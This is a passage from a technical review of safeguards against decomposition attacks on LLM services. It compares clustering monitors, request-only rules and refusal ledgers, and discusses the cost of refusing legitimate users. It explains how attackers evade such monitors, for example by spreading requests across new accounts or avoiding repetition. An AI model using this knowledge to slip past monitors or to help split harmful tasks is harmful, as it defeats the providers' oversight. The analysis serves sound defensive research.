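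Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. Most requests need only a score, an embedding and a search through the cluster centres. If the judge takes three seconds and reads 1% of requests, the average extra delay is only 0.03 seconds, but 1 in 100 requests is delayed by three seconds. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would also have to pay for 100,000 daily reviews.

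Those waits probably don't fall on users at random. Once a cluster has passed its threshold, each new request that joins it goes to the judge, unless the monitor has dropped some of the old evidence. In the example, the next ten people who ask for A would all have to wait, even if the judge allowed every request. Matched-control denial (MCD) would not count these waits.

The order of the evidence also affects how much computation each review takes. A language model can reuse earlier computation as long as the beginning of its input stays the same. Azarafrooz therefore measures how stable a store's order is, as well as how many attacks the judge catches. Putting the most suspicious excerpt first helps the judge find it, but when a new excerpt goes to the top, the model has to reprocess everything from there on. The extra computation matters little while reviews are rare.

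### Results on simulated traffic

The attacks in the simulation were cybersecurity tasks that a supervising model divided among worker agents with limited contexts. In a separate test of the attack, a weak supervisor solved none of ten hard tasks alone, 37% to 40% of them with ten GPT-5.2 workers, and only 20% with twenty. The sample is small, but it suggests that dividing the work more finely can make an attack fail even without a monitor.

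Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks with ten or a hundred times as many benign conversations. They compared their monitor with a standard one that scores each context separately.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
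| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the standard monitor had to disrupt more than twice as many benign conversations to catch 85% of campaigns.

Clustering also caught attacks earlier. At the more sensitive setting, with a hundred times as much benign traffic, it detected them after 25.4 harmful steps, about 32% fewer than the 37.2 steps the standard monitor needed at a setting that caught 68.3% of campaigns. But these campaigns are long, which gives the monitor time to collect evidence, while someone who needs only A, B and C is finished after three steps.

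The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. This happened with ordinary jailbreaks as well as decomposition attacks, because people who try to jailbreak a model reuse variants of the same attempt under different accounts. The monitor is therefore partly detecting repetition, and there is much less of it in a decomposition attack made up of three different requests, each sent once.

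### What the percentages count

A campaign counts as caught if even one of its requests is blocked, so long campaigns are easier to catch. Suppose a campaign has ten conversations and a monitor has a 13% chance of blocking something in each. The monitor then catches the campaign with probability $1-0.87^{10}$, or about 75%, even though it misses most of the conversations. Subtracting the share of caught campaigns from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate (ASR), because the attacker may already have had everything it needed by the time of the block.

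For the same reason, part of the detection rate could come from chance. If the standard monitor refused 2.72% of conversations at random, it would catch about 24% of campaigns with ten conversations, far below the measured 75.0%. With fifty conversations per campaign, it would catch about 75%. But chance doesn't explain why clustering caught more campaigns than the standard monitor at the same false-positive rate, since both were tested on the same campaigns.

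A false positive is a benign conversation that contains a refusal. If each conversation has five requests and the monitor refuses one request in each false positive, the published rate of 1.47% of conversations is about 0.29% of requests. That would be below the 0.5% cap on background blocks, although the published rate looks about three times the cap.

None of these rates can be compared with MCD, because they don't show whose requests were refused. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 benign conversations come from people who want the same operations as an attacker. One monitor refuses all 50 and 200 others, while a second refuses none of the 50 but 250 others. Both have a false-positive rate of 2.5%. If each of the 50 people sent one request, MCD is 100% for the first monitor and zero for the second.

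### More background traffic

For a monitor without memory, more benign traffic means more false alarms but shouldn't change the false-positive rate, because the score of one conversation doesn't depend on the others. With clustering, the score does depend on other conversations. Suppose one benign conversation in 1,000 is about work similar to the attack and looks slightly suspicious. The attack's three entries would then share their cluster with 10 harmless ones if there were 10,000 benign conversations, and with 100 if there were 100,000.

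The harmless entries can then push the cluster past its threshold before any attack begins, and the judge has to find three related requests among 103. To avoid refusing more people, the provider must require stronger evidence, which means the monitor will miss more attacks. The provider could also use smaller clusters, but that might separate A, B and C.

Brown and colleagues say that the monitor's advantage over the standard monitor persists but narrows as the volume of benign traffic grows very large. In the published figures, the monitor's decline is clearer than the narrowing of its lead. With ten times as much benign traffic, it caught up to 87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of no more than 3.09%. With a hundred times as much, it caught 85.0% at a rate of 4.30%. Its lead was between 6 and 12 percentage points in the first case and about 11 in the second, at different false-positive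 rates.

Background traffic affected Isak and Dressman's detectors much less. When they added benign sessions to one user's history, performance hardly changed. But harmless conversations about cooking don't resemble an attack, and one user's history can't include other people's security work. A monitor that combines requests across accounts to catch attackers who use several could include that work.

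Real attacks are probably far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. In the simulation, 100 campaigns of ten conversations each would come with 100,000 benign conversations. The monitor would catch about 66 campaigns and disrupt 1,470 benign conversations, or about 22 for each campaign caught. If benign conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 100,000 to one and the percentages stayed the same, the monitor would disrupt about 22,000 for each campaign caught. The percentages would probably get worse, since the clusters would hold even more harmless material. A provider can raise the proportion of attacks in the traffic it clusters by first filtering out traffic unrelated to security. Brown and colleagues likewise say that clustering helps when the defender can keep benign traffic from overwhelming the harmful conversations.

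### The version that saw only requests

Sun and colleagues adapted the design for their test of rules that use only requests. The adapted rule clusters requests from the whole service and sends suspicious clusters to the same 2-billion-parameter judge that their running-history rule uses. The judge decides whether the requests are complementary steps towards one harmful or unauthorised capability. Under its instructions, duplicates, paraphrases and ordinary related development questions are not enough.

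Calibration set the adapted rule's threshold above 1, as it did for the ledger written by a language model, so neither blocked anything. With the adapted rule, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on both the main evaluation families and the unseen ones. Repeating attempts or grouping accounts differently made no difference because the rule allowed every request.

Sun and colleagues couldn't re-tune the cluster rule as they had the ledger, because they had no cluster-rule scores for the unseen families. Since the rule's scores separated requests for protected operations from background requests well, a lower threshold might have stopped some attacks, but it would probably have blocked matched controls too.

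With the shared template deleted from the requests, the judge gave exactly the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. Its AUROC was near chance because it barely distinguished between any requests, whether attacks or controls. Any threshold would therefore have blocked nearly all of them or nearly none. The judge's small size and short excerpts may have caused this too.

The original monitor also has access to agents' actions and the results from their tools. If three agents under different accounts are all examining the same machine, that is good evidence that they belong together, and some of that evidence comes from outside the request text. There is no such evidence to link three people who each ask for a common piece of code. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their versions don't reproduce systems that observe responses, tools or sessions.

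The 100% ASR is therefore a poor estimate of how the original monitor would perform on the agent attacks it was built for. But a larger judge and full transcripts might not help much with the attacks in Sun and colleagues' test. Each operation in that test has at least ten matched controls, so a cluster containing the attacker's requests for A, B and C would also contain requests for the same operations from dozens of unrelated users. The judge would have to decide whom to deny C without knowing which users already had A and B.

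## An exact ledger, and the price of deciding online

Many of the rules tested so far failed partly because they couldn't identify what a request was for. To remove this source of error, Sun and colleagues also tested a rule that uses the evaluator's own map from requests to operations, which specifies exactly what each answer would supply. The rule records every answer it releases in a ledger. It blocks a request if the answer would complete a protected task in the ledger, and allows it otherwise. The only remaining choice is whose answers to record in the same ledger.

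### One rule, three ledgers

Suppose that strangers have already received B and C, and the attacker now asks for all three operations from three new accounts.

If the service keeps one ledger for everybody, that ledger already contains B and C, so the rule blocks A for the attacker and for all 20 ordinary users who want it. If the service keeps a ledger for each visible group, each of the attacker's accounts has a ledger with at most one entry, and all three requests pass. If it could keep a ledger for each access coalition, it would release two operations to the attacker, refuse the third, and refuse nobody else.

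| Ledger kept for | ASR | MCD |
|---|---|---|
| The whole service | 0% | 22.34% (main evaluation), 25.49% (unseen families) |
| Each visible group, when the attacker uses a new group for each request | 100% | 0% |
| Each access coalition | 0% | 0% |

The last row is only a reference point. Its zeros follow from the definitions and the assumption that no ordinary user collects a whole task. Recognition is perfect in all three rows, so the differences come entirely from how the ledger groups the requests.

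The MCD in the middle row is zero partly because of how Sun and colleagues grouped the controls. A real service using this rule would refuse some people, such as the app customer in the earlier example.

The 22.34% is roughly what we would expect from the number of operations. The main evaluation has 21 tasks with 81 operations in total. Once the service-wide ledger is full, it refuses one operation per task, so if all operations were equally popular, it would refuse 21/81, or 25.9%, of matched controls. The measured rate is somewhat lower because the last operation requested tends to be an unpopular one. With 20 operations per task, the same reasoning gives only 5%, so the figure depends a good deal on the test using tasks with two to six operations.

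Sun and colleagues report zero ASR in all 108 runs of the service-wide ledger, but the runs contain only six distinct results because the ledger ignores accounts, so regrouping the users can't change its decisions. Zero ASR also follows from the design, since a rule with perfect recognition that never releases a complete set can't fail.

Repeated attempts don't help the attacker either, because the rule detects A in any wording. If ordinary users also try up to five times, the rule still leaves about 22% of them without an answer, but the share of their requests it refuses rises to about 59%.

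### An approximate ledger

The prototype rule is a practical approximation of the service-wide ledger. Instead of the evaluator's map, it uses its 365 stored requests, and it matches a new request to one of them if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.93. If a reworded request falls below 0.93, the rule allows it without recording anything, so the attacker may hold operations that the ledger doesn't list.

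The table gives its results for an attacker who tries each operation once. The last column gives the estimated ASR if the same share of requests were refused at random.

| Test | ASR | MCD | ASR with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evaluation | 93.88% | 1.419% | 95% |
| Unseen families | 83.47% | 4.56% | 85% |
| Unseen families, one control per attack request | 27.49% | 17.43% | 52% |

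In the first two rows, the rule did about as well as random refusals. It did clearly better in the last row, perhaps partly because a ledger seldom produces two refusals on the same task. But the replay in that row used only 38 controls at a time, and the rule refused about one in six of them. All three results exceed the 1% cap on MCD.

None of the stored requests belongs to the unseen families. When the rule blocked a request from one of these families, it had apparently wrongly matched the request to an operation from another task. The zero ASR reported earlier came from a test in which the stored requests included the attacker's original requests.

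More accurate recognition would not have helped much at an MCD this low. Under the limit for one attempt, a rule that can't tell attackers from other users and refuses 1.419% of these controls leaves the least protected task with an ASR of at least about 92%. Even the exact ledger has to refuse far more people to lower that ASR much.

### Hitting every completing set

Suppose a task needs only A and B. Ten ordinary users ask for A and two ask for B, each from a separate account. If the service answers one request for A and one for B, it cannot rule out that the same person sent both. To be certain nobody completes the task, it must refuse all ten requests for A or both requests for B.

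Sun and colleagues state this for any number of tasks. Call a group of requests a *completing set* if the answers together complete a task and no smaller part of the group would. Here there are $10 \times 2 = 20$ completing sets, each with one request for A and one for B. A *hitting set* contains at least one request from every completing set. If $S$ is the set of requests that the service blocks and $\tau$ is the size of the smallest hitting set, then safety requires

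$$|S| \ge \tau$$

Suppose $S$ misses one completing set. The service has then released every answer in that set. Since the service can't see who shares answers, its records are consistent with a single coalition having received all of them and completed the task. So $S$ must hit every completing set.

In this example, $\tau$ is 2. The running example has 20 requests for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, which form 160,000 completing sets. Blocking the 20 requests for A hits all of them. When tasks have no operations in common, the smallest hitting set always consists of all the requests for each task's rarest operation. When tasks share operations, it can be smaller.

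The bound holds no matter how often people share answers, but it is strict because the service must be safe under every arrangement its records allow, however unlikely. A service that accepts some risk may refuse fewer people, for example by blocking the two requests for B only half the time.

Evidence about who shares answers makes the bound less severe. Suppose the service has verified that nine of the ten people who want A have no connection with anyone who wants B. Only two completing sets then remain, and both contain the tenth person's request for A, so refusing that one request is enough to block both.

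### The cost of not knowing what comes next

Finding the smallest hitting set requires the whole log. The ledger has only the requests so far, and it allows every request until it has to refuse one. If a request for A arrives first, the ledger allows all ten As and refuses the two Bs, which is the best possible result. But if a request for B arrives first, it allows both Bs and has to refuse all ten As. It can't switch to A when more requests for A arrive, because somebody may already have B.

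If the twelve requests arrive in random order, B comes first one time in six. The expected number of refusals is then

$$\tfrac{1}{6} \times 10 + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 2 \approx 3.3$$

compared with 2 for someone who could read the log in advance. In general, with $a$ requests for A and $b$ for B, the average is $2ab/(a+b)$, which is always less than twice the smaller number.

The difference is smaller in the actual test. Sun and colleagues ran the ledger on 2,167 controls from the main evaluation, after setting some aside for the attacker's repeated attempts. It refused 22.35% of them. The smallest hitting set for the same controls contains 371 requests, or 17.12%, so the ledger refused 1.31 times as many as necessary. The 22.34% in the earlier table also includes runs with fewer controls. Weighting every run by its size gives a ratio of 1.27.

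This extra cost arises because this particular ledger has no information about demand. Sun and colleagues attribute it to a causal rule's inability to see the future, but a causal rule that knew from the start that few people want B could refuse every request for B, including the first, and incur only the offline cost. This is the rule from the section on random draws, with the draw always set to block. A provider with months of past traffic might estimate demand quite well without knowing which request comes next.

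Waiting has an advantage too. If nobody ever asks for A, the ledger refuses no one, while a standing ban on B turns away two people without preventing any attack. A provider that doesn't know which tasks attackers want may therefore prefer the ledger.

But the ledger also lets a single user decide whom the service refuses. Someone who asks for B as soon as the ledger starts can make it refuse everyone who wants A. This person doesn't need to complete an attack or even want A.

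### 155 refusals in a million

Even an MCD as high as 25.49% may affect very few people. In one of the test's traffic mixtures, matched controls make up only 0.061% of benign requests. A million benign requests then include 610 matched controls, of which the service-wide ledger refuses about 155. It refuses no background requests because it recognises operations perfectly, so combined denial is 0.0155% of all benign requests.

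The ledger seems to offer a better tradeoff than the other rules. Granite Guardian stays within both caps, but it would refuse nearly 5,000 of the same million requests and stop almost no attacks. The ledger refuses about one thirtieth as many and stops every attack, although it breaks the cap on MCD.

Sun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They repeat that they report MCD separately because unrelated requests can make a rule's drawbacks look smaller than they are, and add that MCD is the quantity their theoretical limits constrain.

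The reply is a good reason to report MCD, but it doesn't settle whether a provider should use the ledger. That decision depends more on how many people are refused, what each of them loses, and how much harm the refusals prevent than on either percentage. The number of people refused is 155 whether or not the service also answered a million recipe questions. At 100 million benign requests a day with the same mixture, it would be about 15,500 a day.

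The 0.061% also results from how the test mixed its traffic and is not an estimate of demand. In the test's other mixture, with matched controls at 4.99%, the ledger would refuse about 12,700 requests per million (1.27%). A provider would have to measure this share for its own users, and it could be high on a service for programmers.

A more serious difficulty is that the 155 refusals assume perfect recognition. If a real ledger misclassified 0.1% of background requests as the operation it was refusing, it would turn away about 1,000 more people per million, over six times the exact ledger's total. According to Sun and colleagues, among the settings of the prototype rule that reached zero ASR, the one with the fewest benign refusals would refuse 0.0931% of benign requests in this mixture, or 931 per million.

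A provider could still reasonably accept refusing some legitimate users. The case for this is strongest for a short list of tasks that could do very serious harm, each with an operation that few people need and that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. It would help if people who were refused could appeal, or get the operation after showing who they are. The case is much weaker for a long list of moderately harmful tasks, because the ledger eventually refuses an operation for each one. It is also weak if the operation is a routine piece of code, because the ledger would refuse many ordinary users, while the attacker could probably find the code in a textbook or get it from another company's model.

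### Databases that refuse questions

The statistical databases mentioned at the start let researchers ask for totals and averages but not individual records. An *auditor* refuses a query if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish online auditing from offline auditing, which checks a finished list of queries and answers for leaks. The ledger does the same job as an online auditor, but it checks whether an answer would complete a task rather than reveal a secret.

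If the auditor runs the offline check before each answer, its refusals can themselves reveal secrets. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of the 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing*, identified this flaw.

Suppose three employees earn 50,000 each. A user asks for the total and learns that it is 150,000, which doesn't reveal any one salary. The user then asks for the highest salary. The auditor looks up the answer, 50,000, and refuses to give it because it would reveal every salary. Three salaries of at most 50,000 can add up to 150,000 only if they are all equal. If the highest salary had been more than 50,000, say 60,000, the answer would not have shown who earned what, and the auditor would have given it. The user can therefore work out from the refusal that all three earn 50,000. Shmatikov gives the same example with smaller numbers and credits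 it to Nissim.

A refusal can also reveal private information when combined with a later answer. Suppose three people have test scores between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a score to within a point. It refuses to give the sum of the first two scores. The user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100, since otherwise the sum would have been safe to release. The auditor then reveals that the second and third scores sum to 50. This rules out a second score near 100, so the first two scores are close to 0 and the third is close to 50.

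The remedy is a *simulatable* auditor, which decides using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers. The user could have predicted its decision and so learns nothing from it. But it must refuse more often. After giving the total, it must always refuse to give the highest salary, because if the three salaries were equal, the answer would reveal all of them.

A refusal from an LLM service reveals less in one respect, because it contains none of the code for A. But a service-wide ledger still reveals information about other users. When it refuses A, anyone who knows the list of protected tasks can infer that somebody has already received B and C. A company could learn this way whether anyone else was working on a similar product. A standing ban on A would avoid this problem, and so would a separate ledger for each user, since its decisions would depend only on that user's own requests.

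Because users can collude, a database auditor, like the LLM service, must choose between a separate ledger for each user and a joint one. Suppose one user asks for the total of three salaries and another asks for the total of the first two. Neither answer is harmful alone, but subtracting the second from the first gives the third salary. An auditor with separate ledgers answers both queries, while one with a joint ledger refuses the second user, even if the two users have never met. A single user can also often isolate a small group of records with a *tracker*, a series of permitted queries whose combined answers reveal the group's data. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control*, trackers are feasible for any small group and don't take many resources.

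Instead of refusing a query, a database can add random noise to the answer. If each user received independent noise, users who pooled their answers could average much of it away. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (2010) avoids this by generating each noisier answer from the previous, less noisy one rather than from the data. Users who pool their answers then learn no more about the database than the one with the least noisy answer could learn alone.

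Other guarantees depend on how many accounts collude. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) adds noise to systems that search several customers' documents to help a language model answer. Its formal guarantee holds only if the number of colluding accounts stays below a chosen maximum, and its test for larger groups works only for attackers whose queries follow certain patterns.

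Noise works for databases because it hides individual salaries while leaving totals accurate enough for most research, even if they are off by 1%. It works much less well for code, because a small random change can stop the code from working for anyone.
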